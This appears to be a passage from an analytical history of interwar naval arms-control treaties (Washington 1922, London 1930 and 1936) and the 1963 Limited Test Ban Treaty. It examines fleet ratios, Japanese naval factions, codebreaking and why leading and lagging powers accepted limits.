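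Politicians in Washington had less confidence in the programme. Congress had disapproved of a further expansion plan in 1919, and the government elected in 1920 had little enthusiasm for a larger navy. Hughes also argued that if the ships were finished, other states would build rivals to them and the race would continue for as long as anyone could afford it. A fleet that outclassed Britain's would then have needed new money every year from a legislature reluctant to provide it.

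The unfinished ships were therefore more valuable in a negotiation than their prospects in Congress suggested. Britain and Japan had to assume that the United States would complete them, but Hughes had reason to doubt that Congress would pay for all of them and for the ships that would have to follow. He offered to scrap them and in return obtained equality with Britain and a lead over Japan.

The later record fits this reading. According to United States Cryptologic History, the United States was unwilling to build even what the treaty permitted, and its actual position fell behind Britain's, to almost 5-4-3. This is weaker evidence than a forecast from 1921 would be, because the treaty may have made Congress less willing to spend. Congress might also have paid to finish battleships that were already 80 percent complete, even if it refused to start new ones.

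### Japan's 60 percent

Since 1907, Japanese naval policy had rested on the claim that Japan needed a navy 70 percent as strong as America's. Sadao Asada, in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, traces the number to planners' assumption that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need at least 1.5 times the strength of the defending fleet.

Under the Japanese rule, an attacking fleet needed 1.5 times the defender's strength. An American fleet of 100 would fall short against a Japanese fleet of 70, where the ratio is 1.43, but would have more than it needed against a fleet of 60, where the ratio is 1.67. To stay below the 1.5 threshold, Japan needed a fleet more than 66.7 percent the size of the American one. A compromise at 65 percent would not have satisfied the rule, since it would have given the Americans a ratio of 1.54.

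A Japanese allowance of 70 percent of the American one would have been 367,500 tons. An attacker would have needed half again as much to beat that, or 551,250 tons, which is 26,250 more than the United States was allowed. To beat the 315,000 tons that Japan actually received, an attacker needed 472,500, which left the United States 52,500 to spare. The dispute was over the difference between the two Japanese allowances, which was also 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size.

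American planners seem to have used much the same rule. Japan obtained a copy of a confidential American war plan in 1920, and its naval staff concluded from this and other intelligence that the US Navy thought it needed a margin of at least three to two. Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief naval expert in the Japanese delegation, believed this shared rule explained why the United States insisted on 60 percent and Japan on 70.

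His superior, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, thought the calculation was beside the point. He had designed the eight-eight fleet, but as early as February 1919 he told a Diet committee that in a competition with the United States "we are simply not up to it". Japan was in a postwar recession, and he believed that armaments were of little use without the industry and trade to support them. He sought security by avoiding war with the United States. Hughes's speech astonished him, but he decided at once that Japan had to accept the proposal.

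Katō Kanji drew the opposite conclusion from the same industrial weakness. He argued that American industry could turn out a new fleet soon after a war began, so a small peacetime navy was safe for the United States but not for Japan. If the United States could outbuild Japan after a treaty collapsed, Japan's 60 percent ratio would soon fall much lower. His point about breakout is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Japan would have been safer without a treaty, because American factories would then have been building warships against Japan in peacetime too.

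Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō won because of his personal authority. A navy committee had told him in July 1921 that Japan "absolutely requires" 70 percent or more, and he ignored it. Prime Minister Hara Kei had made him chief delegate because he believed no civilian could restrain the navy. By the time Katō Kanji cabled his dissent to Tokyo without his chief's knowledge, Katō Tomosaburō had already secured approval through a private channel, including from Fleet Admiral Tōgō, the navy's most revered figure.

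### The freeze on Pacific bases

Katō Tomosaburō obtained a freeze on fortifications in return for accepting 60 percent. He considered American bases in the Philippines and Guam more important than a few points of the ratio. Article XIX of the treaty bound the United States, Britain and Japan to leave their fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific as they were. They could not build new bases or fortifications there, strengthen coast defences, or expand facilities for repairing and maintaining ships.

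The boundaries of the fortification freeze favoured Japan. For the United States, the freeze covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians but not Hawaii. For Britain, it covered Hong Kong and the island possessions east of 110° east longitude, apart from those of Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so Britain could still fortify Singapore. Japan could not fortify its outlying islands, including Formosa, the Bonins and the Kuriles, but could still fortify its main home islands. A Japanese fleet in the western Pacific would fight close to its own dockyards, while the nearest American base that could be enlarged was in Hawaii, more than 8,000 kilometres from Manila.

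A small loss would have cancelled the American margin. If a tenth of the American fleet had missed the decisive battle because it was under repair, guarding supply ships or on duty in the Atlantic, the ratio would have been 90/60, or 1.5. If a fifth had been absent, the ratio would have been 1.33, which was better for Japan than having 70 percent and facing the full American fleet. By the Japanese navy's own rule, the freeze could therefore easily have been worth more than the extra ten points. Neither side could know how large the effect would be, but Asada concludes that the treaty made it infeasible for either navy to wage an offensive war across the Pacific. The freeze also gave Japan a continuing reason to comply, because the Americans would be free to fortify Guam if the treaty ended.

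### Yardley's codebreaking

American codebreakers secretly read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, which revealed the lowest ratio that Japan would accept. Hughes could therefore hold out for 60 percent knowing that the Japanese were unlikely to walk away. The codebreakers worked for Herbert Yardley's bureau, later known as the Black Chamber, which the State Department and the army funded. The U.S. Army credits his team with deciphering or translating nearly 5,000 messages over a few months.

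The NSA credits Yardley's work with enabling the United States to out-negotiate Japan. According to the agency's own historical study, however, the decrypts helped the Americans push Japan down from 70 percent, but the same ratio might have emerged anyway. Britain and the United States both demanded it and were in a strong position, and the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit without access to the decrypts.

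Asada's account supports the cautious view. If Katō Tomosaburō made up his mind when he heard Hughes's speech, the Americans learned of his decision from the decrypts, but the decrypts did not cause it. Their main use would have been to keep Hughes from offering a compromise out of nervousness. A compromise at 65 percent would have given Japan another 26,250 tons, less than one battleship.

Codebreaking made no difference on the questions between Britain and the United States. Yardley's bureau had little success with secret British messages. British codebreakers could read the main American and Japanese codes, but the important telegrams between Tokyo and Washington did not travel over cables Britain could tap. Hughes was in Washington and had no need to telegraph his plans. He kept them so secret that Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, had to work out his country's position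 while he sat waiting to reply.

### What each side expected from a race

All three governments may have signed because each expected to do worse without a treaty. The table below uses tonnage figures to test this roughly. It starts with the ships that each navy was to keep and adds new ones under different assumptions. It excludes older ships, and for unbuilt British and Japanese ships it uses the average size of those already begun or ordered.

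| Assumption | United States (thousand tons) | Britain | Japan | Britain as share of US | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new ships | 501 | 580 | 300 | 116% | 60% |
| All three complete the new ships on Hughes's list | 1,119 | 752 | 589 | 67% | 53% |
| The same, but Congress pays for only half the American tonnage | 810 | 752 | 589 | 93% | 73% |
| The US completes its list, Britain builds 12 ships and Japan its whole eight-eight fleet | 1,119 | 1,096 | 919 | 98% | 82% |

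Without a treaty, Japan could have ended up with anything from 53 to 82 percent of American strength, and Britain with two-thirds to near equality, depending on who kept paying. Katō Tomosaburō did not believe that Japan could afford the scenario in the last row, and he also had to allow for further American programmes after that of 1916. British ministers thought they might manage something like it, but they dreaded the cost. Hughes saw the third row as the danger.

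Statements by Japan's navy minister and projections by the British Admiralty are good evidence of these fears, but the evidence for the United States is mostly indirect. Still, the pattern matches the case of mutual pessimism in the previous section, in which neither side has to compensate the other for a freeze. Japan did receive some compensation, in Article XIX, which suggests that pessimism alone was not enough to make it accept 60 percent. The NSA's study concludes that Japan did better in naval matters than Britain or the United States, because it scrapped the least and would have fallen much further behind in a continued race.

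The treaty's terms were not inevitable. Maurer points out that the participants expected an agreement that would let the Americans finish their programme and the others build some ships in reply, whereas some scholars think the treaty recorded decisions the governments would have taken anyway. The Japanese navy had prepared several plans for a reduced eight-eight fleet, and the British delegation also envisaged new construction. Lloyd George stayed at home, although his ambassador and Winston Churchill urged him to attend the opening. Maurer takes his absence as a sign that he did not expect success.

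Pessimism was also far from universal within each government. Katō Kanji never accepted that Japan had gained anything, and on the day Japan agreed to 60 percent he was heard shouting that war with America had begun. The cuts that followed won him supporters. The naval academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one, and many officers resented the loss of careers even more than the loss of ships. Katō Kanji became vice-chief of the naval staff in May 1922. In February 1923 Japan adopted a new defence policy that named the United States as the main enemy of both its army and navy and described a clash as inevitable. Katō Tomosaburō, by then prime minister and gravely ill, reluctantly consented. He died in August, a week after the treaty came into force.

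## The London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936: a shifted ratio and Japan's exit

The Washington treaty stopped nearly all battleship building, and the three main navies turned to cruisers, the smaller and faster warships that scout for a fleet and protect or attack merchant shipping. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. The maximum soon became the standard size, because no navy wanted cruisers weaker than those it might meet.

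By 1927 Japan was ahead of the United States in this competition. Jon Hoffman, a US Marine Corps major who taught history at the Naval Academy, puts Japan's modern cruisers that year at 214,000 tons, counting those under construction, against 155,000 for the United States. That gave Japan 138 percent of the American tonnage in modern cruisers, though its battleship allowance was 60 percent of the American one.

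### The failure at Geneva

In June 1927 President Calvin Coolidge brought Britain and Japan to a conference at Geneva to extend the limits to smaller warships. France and Italy declined to come. The Americans proposed to apply the 5:5:3 ratio again, with 300,000 tons of cruisers each for the United States and Britain and 180,000 for Japan. They wanted 25 of their own cruisers to be the largest type, because the United States had few overseas bases and needed ships with a long range.

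Britain accepted equality in principle, but at a much higher tonnage. To protect its trade routes, it wanted 70 cruisers totalling about 560,000 tons, most of them smaller and cheaper than the American ones. The Admiralty also hoped to get rid of the 8-inch gun. The American limit would have allowed Britain only 37 cruisers of 8,000 tons each. To match the British figure, the United States would have had to more than triple its modern cruiser tonnage.

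Japan asked for 70 percent, but the British and Americans deadlocked over cruisers before that could matter, and the Geneva conference ended in August. Roger Dingman, in his history of the treaties for the U.S. Naval Institute, also blames bad temper and inattention. Before the talks an American admiral threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by "unlimited wealth", and no head of government staked his prestige on the result. According to *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*, the governments concluded that naval specialists could not agree and should only advise in future. Cruisers are easy to count, so monitoring was not the obstacle, and the failure at Geneva is a small piece of evidence against Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control fails.

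Britain and the United States settled most of their quarrel in 1929, when they agreed on a limit of 50 cruisers and 339,000 tons, according to *The Geneva Naval Conference, 1927*. The Spectator (1930) reported that Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, found the change in Britain's position remarkable. He told the Senate that his delegation no longer believed Britain was building against the United States.

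### The limits of 1930

All five naval powers met in London in January 1930, but only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted tonnage limits on their smaller warships. The treaty text in NavWeaps gives these limits for the end of 1936, from which Japan's share follows:

| Category | United States (tons) | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
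| Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

The treaty allowed the United States more heavy cruisers than Britain, and Britain more light ones. The Americans could swap each of their last three heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light ones, which in effect set an exchange rate between the two types. If they swapped all three, they would have 338,998 tons of cruisers, two tons less than Britain.

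Japan obtained its 70 percent overall but not in heavy cruisers, which its admirals cared about most. David Reed, an American senator, and Matsudaira Tsuneo, Japan's ambassador in London, worked out a compromise. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers to Japan's 12. It planned to have 15 ready by 1935 and could complete the last three no earlier than 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. Japan would therefore have 72 percent of the American heavy cruiser tonnage in 1935 and at least 68 percent at the end of 1936, and its share would not fall to 60 percent until 1938. The treaty expired on 31 December 1936, before Japan's share could fall that far.

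Japan gained equality in submarines, but at a lower tonnage than it wanted. It had asked for 78,000 tons, and the Americans brought it down to 52,700 by accepting the same limit themselves. The parties also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and agreed to dispose of five British battleships, three American and one Japanese. That left Britain and the United States with 15 each and Japan with 9, a ratio of exactly 5:5:3.

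### Why Washington and London accepted a higher ratio

The treaty allowed the United States the most heavy cruisers, but it did not have the most in service. The next table counts completed ships by the date they entered service.

| | United States | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty limit | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| April 1930, when the treaty was signed | 2 | 8 | 400% |
| End of 1933 | 10 | 12 | 120% |
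| End of 1935 | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| December 1941 | 18 | 18 | 100% |

Japan's treaty ratio could therefore rise even as its actual strength relative to the United States fell. The Peace Economy Project points out that a strict 5:3 ratio would have allowed Japan 10 heavy cruisers when it already had 12 built or under construction. To get that ratio, the Americans would have had to persuade Japan to scrap new ships. A limit of 12 let Japan keep those ships but add no more, while the United States could build up to 18. For heavy and light cruisers combined, the American limit was more than twice the modern tonnage that Hoffman gives for 1927, while Japan's was slightly below its own 1927 figure.

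President Herbert Hoover defended the treaty in his *Statement on the Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (1930), arguing that the alternative was to spend an enormous sum "to catch up with competitors", with no assurance of reaching parity. In July, according to Papers Past's *London Naval Treaty*, he told the Senate that it was folly to think the richest nation could simply outbuild the rest. The Depression strengthened his case because all three governments believed that cutting their spending would help restore prosperity. The Senate approved the treaty by 58 votes to 9.

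The British could follow Japan's side of the bargaining because their codebreakers read nearly all of its messages. Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930* counts 397 decrypted telegrams from all the delegations. The British took until 14 March to decipher a telegram of 8 February in which the navy ministry in Tokyo told its delegates to be firm. Also on 14 March, the Japanese delegates cabled home that they were unlikely to get better terms, and the British read this five days later. By then Reed and Matsudaira had produced their compromise, so the decrypt came too late to shape the terms, though it may have encouraged the British to hold to them.

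### The American fleet that Congress did not build

For years the United States made little use of its allowances. Hoffman writes that from 1923 to 1932 Congress authorised one aircraft carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, and slowed work on them. Hoover asked for no new ships during his presidency.

The same was true of carriers. Hoffman gives Japan 79,000 tons in 1936, close to its limit of 81,000, while the United States was more than 50,000 tons below its limit of 135,000. On those figures Japan had at least 93 percent of the American tonnage, instead of the 60 percent set by the limits. His count is only approximate, since he wrongly says Japan had scrapped the small carrier *Hōshō*, which survived the Second World War.

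Franklin Roosevelt began to close the gap soon after he took office in 1933. He spent nearly $250 million of economic recovery money on warships, because Congress was still reluctant to fund the navy directly. In 1934 he persuaded Congress to authorise more than a hundred ships and over a thousand aircraft, to be built over eight years.

Congress's vote to build up to the treaty limits may have made the treaties less acceptable to Japan. While the Americans neglected their fleet, the ratio had little practical effect on Japan, even if Japanese officers resented it. After the vote, Japan could expect its actual naval strength relative to the United States to fall towards the treaty ratio, even though the treaty hadn't changed.

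### Treaty Faction and Fleet Faction

By then the Japanese navy had split into two groups of officers, as Peter Mauch describes in the commentary that accompanies the telegrams in Webster. One, the Treaty Faction, followed the late Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had accepted 60 percent at Washington. Its members thought that the navy existed to deter the United States, and that American industry would prevent Japan from winning even with a 70 percent ratio. They also expected an unlimited race to leave Japan worse off than a treaty would. Admiral Suzuki Kantarō said that only the mediocre could insist on 70 percent or nothing.

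The Fleet Faction, led by Katō Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, thought Japan's navy existed to fight the United States and so needed 70 percent of American strength in every important class of ship. If the London conference failed, the faction expected to reach that ratio by building. This expectation had some basis in 1930, given how little the Americans had built.

The factions sometimes sounded alike to foreigners. Rear Admiral Hori Teikichi, a known supporter of limits, wrote the uncompromising telegram of 8 February. Mauch suggests that the Treaty Faction needed visible concessions from the Americans to overcome its opponents at home.

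Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the compromise because Japan could not afford a naval race and he did not want to be blamed for breaking up the conference. Stimson also hinted that Britain and the United States might otherwise sign without Japan. Hamaguchi obtained the emperor's support, but the Naval General Staff accused him of infringing its right of command. Six weeks after the Privy Council approved the treaty, a nationalist shot him, and he died the next year. Katō Kanji's supporters then gradually drove the Treaty Faction from positions of influence.

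Japan's army invaded Manchuria in 1931, and in 1933 Japan announced it was leaving the League of Nations. At preliminary naval talks in London in late 1934, the Japanese asked for a "common upper limit", meaning equal fleets for the three main naval powers. On 19 December the Privy Council approved ending the Washington treaty, to great rejoicing, according to Papers Past. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system". He delivered the notice on 29 December, as the treaty required two years' notice before its earliest possible end. An American telegram in the Office of the Historian's collection conceded that Japan had a legal right to leave.

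*Japan to Act* (Papers Past) reports that Japan offered to give up half its navy if the other powers accepted the same maximum. The Japanese navy held that an attacker needed 1.5 times the defender's strength, so by its own rule two equal fleets would both have been safe. But the Americans had to defend two oceans. With equal fleets, if they kept a third of theirs in the Atlantic, Japan would have had the 1.5 to 1 advantage it needed to attack in the Pacific. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation at the next conference, made the same objection in general terms. In his *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), he told senators that parity would amount to Japanese superiority because the powers differed in their needs and vulnerability.

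The second London conference opened in December 1935, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. Their exit only partly fits the theory set out earlier, which predicts that a rising follower will leave a treaty when its prospects improve. Japan left just as the Americans had begun to build. Its admirals either misjudged how far the United States would go or cared more about equal status than about the resulting naval balance. Dingman's account of the U.S. Naval Institute conference history supports the second explanation, since it describes how ratios had become measures of standing as well as safety.

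### The Anglo-German agreement and the treaty of 1936

The Versailles treaty had forbidden Germany large battleships and all submarines, but Hitler was already rearming. In June 1935 Britain made its own ratio treaty with Germany, which allowed the German fleet up to 35 percent of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage. In submarines Germany could have 45 percent, and could claim full equality if it decided circumstances required it. For battleships, 35 percent of Britain's Washington allowance came to about 184,000 tons. Germany needed years to build that much, so the limit hardly restrained it before Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

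Japan's battleship allowance was 60 percent of Britain's, Germany's was 35 percent and Italy's was 33 percent. Each ratio looked safe for Britain on its own, but together they added up to 128 percent. A leader with several followers can keep its lead over each and still be weaker than all of them combined.

After Japan walked out, Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty in March 1936 that did not limit total tonnage. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, kept the 35,000-ton maximum for battleships and lowered the maximum for carriers to 23,000 tons. Each party had to announce its yearly building programme and give details of each ship at least four months before laying its keel.

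The parties also gave themselves several ways out:

- Battleship guns could not exceed 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any signatory of the Washington treaty failed to accept it by April 1937. Japan refused, so it rose.
- A party at war could suspend any of its obligations.
- If a state outside the treaty built or authorised an oversized ship, the parties could exceed the limits too, after three months' notice and consultation.
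- A party could change its yearly programme if other circumstances affected its security, but another party's building within the limits did not count as a reason.

In 1938, when Japan would not disclose what it was building, the three parties raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons.

### Cheating on weight

Navies could count one another's ships but could not easily check their displacement. Hoffman reports that Japan understated the displacement of new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons. Italy built heavy cruisers well above the 10,000-ton limit. In 1934, while still bound by the Washington treaty, it also began two battleships that displaced more than 40,000 tons instead of the permitted 35,000. Germany declared the *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, though it displaced more than 41,000. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were also 3,000 tons over their limit, the same amount that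 the Washington treaty let navies add to existing ships for protection.

Japan also prepared to exceed the treaty limits lawfully once they expired. It built four *Mogami*-class cruisers with 6.1-inch guns, the largest allowed on a light cruiser, and replaced those guns with 8-inch ones after the treaties ended. Two more cruisers were planned as light cruisers but completed with 8-inch guns. These six ships raised Japan's total of heavy cruisers from 12 to 18, equal to that of the United States.

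Hoffman doubts that the extra weight decided any battle. He attributes Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons. The giant battleship *Yamato*, which critics often cite as a violation, was legal because Japan laid its keel in 1937.

### Did the treaties hurt the leaders?

The limits saved money, but the amount is hard to measure. Hoover estimated in his *Statement About the London Naval Conference* that the world would save perhaps $2.5 billion compared with the programmes discussed at Geneva. He was promoting the treaty, and some of the ships in those programmes might never have been funded. Still, the three main navies began no new battleships between 1922 and the end of 1936, apart from the two that the Washington treaty allowed Britain.

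The pause also favoured carriers. Hoffman notes that all three navies would otherwise have built more battleships, and the US Navy's General Board ranked carriers last in its requests. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* existed only because the treaty let the Americans reuse the hulls of cancelled battlecruisers. But Japan also converted two hulls into carriers, the *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

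Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a widely read history of the US Navy in the Second World War, thought the country would have been better prepared if it had signed none of the treaties. The freeze on Pacific bases left Guam and the Philippines exposed, and Americans suffered heavy losses recovering them. The limits also gave Congress a respectable excuse for not building, and shipyards and armour factories lose skilled workers during a long pause. Britain had lost so much capacity by the late 1930s that it ordered armour from Czechoslovakia.

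Hoffman replies that Congress would not have paid for a larger navy anyway. It was already cutting naval budgets before the Washington conference met. The best evidence is what the United States did where the treaties set no limits. Between 1922 and 1930 it could build any number of cruisers, yet Japan overtook it. It could fortify Hawaii but spent almost nothing there. In 1939, after the freeze on bases had ended, Congress refused to pay for improvements to the harbour at Guam.

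This answers most of Morison's case, but the treaties themselves may still have encouraged the neglect. The 1930 treaty in particular seems to have helped the United States, because it held Japan to 12 heavy cruisers while the Americans caught up. The U.S. Naval Institute history adds that the limits pushed American officers to design longer-range submarines and carriers and to plan a Pacific campaign without forward bases. It judges the results for Britain less favourably, saying that the Washington treaty prolonged the navy's superiority but also its reliance on battleships and the base at Singapore.

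The fight over ratios fed a resentment in Japan that helped bring down the officers most opposed to war with America. Japanese writers after 1945 still tended to regret the end of the treaties, under which Japan had prospered and grown stronger relative to its rivals.

In December 1941 the United States had 17 battleships to Japan's 10, so Japan was still at 59 percent. But only nine of the American battleships were in the Pacific, and the three American carriers there faced ten Japanese carriers, six of them large. Congress had voted in July 1940 to expand the navy by about 70 percent. Japanese planners expected their overall strength to peak at around 70 percent of the American total in late 1941, then fall to about half by 1943. The Fleet Faction had reached its ratio by building more ships, as it had promised, but the Treaty Faction had been right that Japan could not keep that ratio.

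## The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963: slowing a rival's weapons research

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 restricted the nuclear tests from which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union learned to build better weapons. Unlike the naval treaties, which limited ships, it did not limit how many weapons the three countries could build.

### What a nuclear test teaches

U.S. officials sorted nuclear tests by purpose. A proof test checks that a weapon already in the stockpile works. A development test shows whether a new design releases the energy its designers predicted, and an effects test measures what an explosion does to other objects, such as a missile in flight.

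Designers particularly wanted to raise the yield-to-weight ratio, a weapon's explosive force relative to its weight. A missile can carry only a limited weight, so a higher ratio allows the same missile to carry a more powerful warhead, or more than one warhead.

A test ban slows such improvements on both sides. Suppose one could score design skill, with the leader at 100 and the follower at 80. If the leader gains 6 points a year and the follower gains 10, the follower catches up in five years. If a ban cuts the leader's gain to 5 and the follower's to 6, catching up takes 20 years, though both sides keep improving.

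### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Radioactive fallout had made nuclear testing unpopular by the mid-1950s. The National Security Archive (2003) counts 231 American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. That summer experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October. All three powers hurried through some last tests before that date, and the Soviet Union held two more in the first days of November.

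Eisenhower's scientific advisers thought a halt to nuclear testing would benefit the United States. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe expected the country to be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapons by the end of 1958. Lewis Strauss wanted to keep testing. He had just stepped down as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the warheads. Eisenhower told him that the commission's policy offered nothing except an endless arms race.

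Talks on a permanent ban stalled over underground explosions, partly because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. This made a hidden test seem much harder to distinguish from an earthquake. The analysts' work was so secret that no one found the error for several years.

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and on 30 October it exploded a bomb of at least 50 megatons, the largest ever tested. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, later described the resumption as a break "after long preparations". But he also told the Senate, in a debate reproduced in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), that the Soviets had broken no treaty. On the Western side, France had begun testing in 1960, and the American laboratories had taken on staff during the pause. Secretary of Defense Robert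 McNamara had already recommended preparing to resume before the Soviets did, as he told John McCloy in *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President’s Adviser on Disarmament*.

The Soviets also had a reason to break out because they were behind. That September, a Soviet diplomat complained that the United States had carried out over a hundred tests, compared with his country's 70. The American total was actually closer to 200.

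The American response shows how much advance preparation mattered. President Kennedy wanted the first American test to be bigger than the first Soviet one, which he believed was about 100 kilotons, but the Atomic Energy Commission could manage only a 2.6-kiloton underground test on 15 September 1961. American atmospheric tests didn't begin until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet series started, though Kennedy's own reluctance caused some of the delay. In December 1961, American and British experts told him that the United States still led overall but could fall behind in two or three years without atmospheric tests of its own, especially in missile defence.

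### Who was ahead in 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union exploded more than 200 devices in 1961 and 1962. With nearly 200 earlier American tests and about 70 earlier Soviet ones, they had conducted at least roughly 470 by the time they signed the treaty, and each country had learned different things from its tests.

| Area | Ahead in 1963 | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Small and medium warheads, force for weight | United States | Underground tests continue |
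| Experience of underground testing | United States | No limit |
| Very large bombs | Soviet Union | No full-scale tests |
| Effects of explosions at high altitude | Soviet Union | No tests |
| Number of missiles | United States | No limit |

In July 1962, McNamara told Kennedy that a total test ban would probably favour the United States, because it would slow both sides' progress in yield-to-weight ratios while the Americans were ahead in developing small, powerful weapons. He also argued that a ban on atmospheric tests alone would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating there.

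Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate on 13 August 1963 that American nuclear forces were "manifestly superior". According to Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara’s Senate Testimony Today*, he said that the United States had more than 500 missiles and would have 1,700 by 1966, while the Soviet Union had only a fraction as many. Cameron adds that McNamara thought the treaty could even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at the underground testing it allowed. Kennedy also claimed, in his message to the Senate, that the United States had more experience of such testing than any other nation. Underground tests cost more than atmospheric ones, so the treaty pushed both countries towards a more expensive method that the United States knew better.

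It is uncertain how much this slowed the Soviets. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy, had told other officials that American underground testing was much slower than expected and gave inferior measurements, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. The Soviets presumably had the same problems and less practice. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963), the heads of the American armed services, admitted that the United States could not properly detect and analyse small Soviet tests. The claim that the Soviets would fall further behind underground therefore rested more on American experience than on knowledge of Soviet testing.

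Very large bombs were the clearest exception to American superiority. The Joint Chiefs estimated the largest Soviet test at about 58 megatons and counted 34 high-yield devices in the latest Soviet series alone. A month before the treaty, CIA director McCone (1963) warned in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense* that an effective ban would preserve the Soviet lead in weapons of 13 to 100 megatons.

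McNamara conceded that the treaty would keep the United States from developing a 100-megaton bomb, but he did not think the country needed one. Time's *Defense* reported his view that American designers could produce a 50- to 60-megaton bomb for the B-52 without testing, and a 35-megaton missile warhead with underground tests. The treaty preserved a lead for each side, and McNamara considered the American lead more useful.

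Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, was the treaty's best-known scientific opponent. For years he had argued that the Soviets could hide underground tests by muffling their seismic signals. That was a serious objection to a total ban but had little force against a treaty that allowed underground tests. According to Past Daily, in 1963 he also stressed missile defence, where he thought atmospheric tests had helped the Soviets move ahead.

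McNamara answered that only two of the six main design factors he listed for a missile defence, warhead technology and resistance to blackout, depended on atmospheric testing. The others included reaction speed and the ability to tell warheads from decoys. Blackout occurs when a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere blinds a defender's radar. He said designers could make satisfactory progress on warheads through underground tests, but on blackout he could promise only to "design around the remaining uncertainties", an answer that Time called lame. Teller had the stronger argument on this point. The ban also stopped the Soviets from learning more about blackout, but they had better data than the Americans when it took effect.

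Fulbright told the Senate that every witness before his committee except Teller believed the United States was ahead. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American nuclear bombers and missiles, agreed that it was ahead at the time. But Time reported that in a secret hearing he doubted whether the country could or would stay ahead under the treaty.

### Why the Soviet Union signed

In March 1963 Senator Frank Church, who supported a ban, said the Soviets did not want to stop testing while the United States was superior, The Harvard Crimson reported. The limited treaty avoided this problem because it did not require them to stop testing altogether. When China attacked the treaty, the Soviet government replied that it could still test underground and enlarge its stockpile.

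Fulbright thought the tests of 1961 and 1962 had convinced Soviet scientists that they had reached rough parity in many critical areas. If he was right, both governments thought the treaty was well timed, the United States because it would preserve a lead and the Soviet Union because it had little left to catch up. A lagging power with that belief loses nothing by a slowdown and needs no compensation for accepting one. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both sides, and Fulbright expected the Soviet leaders to welcome the chance to spend less on weapons and more on consumer goods.

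The treaty also spared the Soviets the inspections that had held up the talks. By early 1963 the Americans had lowered their demand from 20 inspections a year to eight or ten, and Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five. Khrushchev would accept no more than three, and in July he withdrew that offer. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get observers into a closed country. The episode fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why states refuse monitoring.

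### The Joint Chiefs' price

The Joint Chiefs could have sunk the treaty by testifying against it. In April 1963 they had opposed any ban that did not leave a class of tests too small to detect, below which the United States could test legally. Only energetic testing "in all environments", they wrote, could achieve or maintain superiority in every area of nuclear weapons technology. A treaty that allowed underground testing met part of this objection. For the rest they demanded four safeguards, whose text appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2009 report for Congress:

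- a comprehensive and aggressive programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that would attract and keep good scientists
- facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" on these points in a letter of 10 September. This won over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and on 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The total ban of 1996 had its own safeguards.

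The third safeguard was to stay ready to resume atmospheric testing in case of another breakout like that of 1961. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), a hearing record, gives the targets: proof tests within about two months of a decision to resume, development tests within three and effects tests within six. The government was already improving its base on Johnston Island in the Pacific to meet them. It maintained facilities, ships, aircraft and staff for atmospheric testing until 1993, at a total cost of between $1.6 billion and $3 billion.

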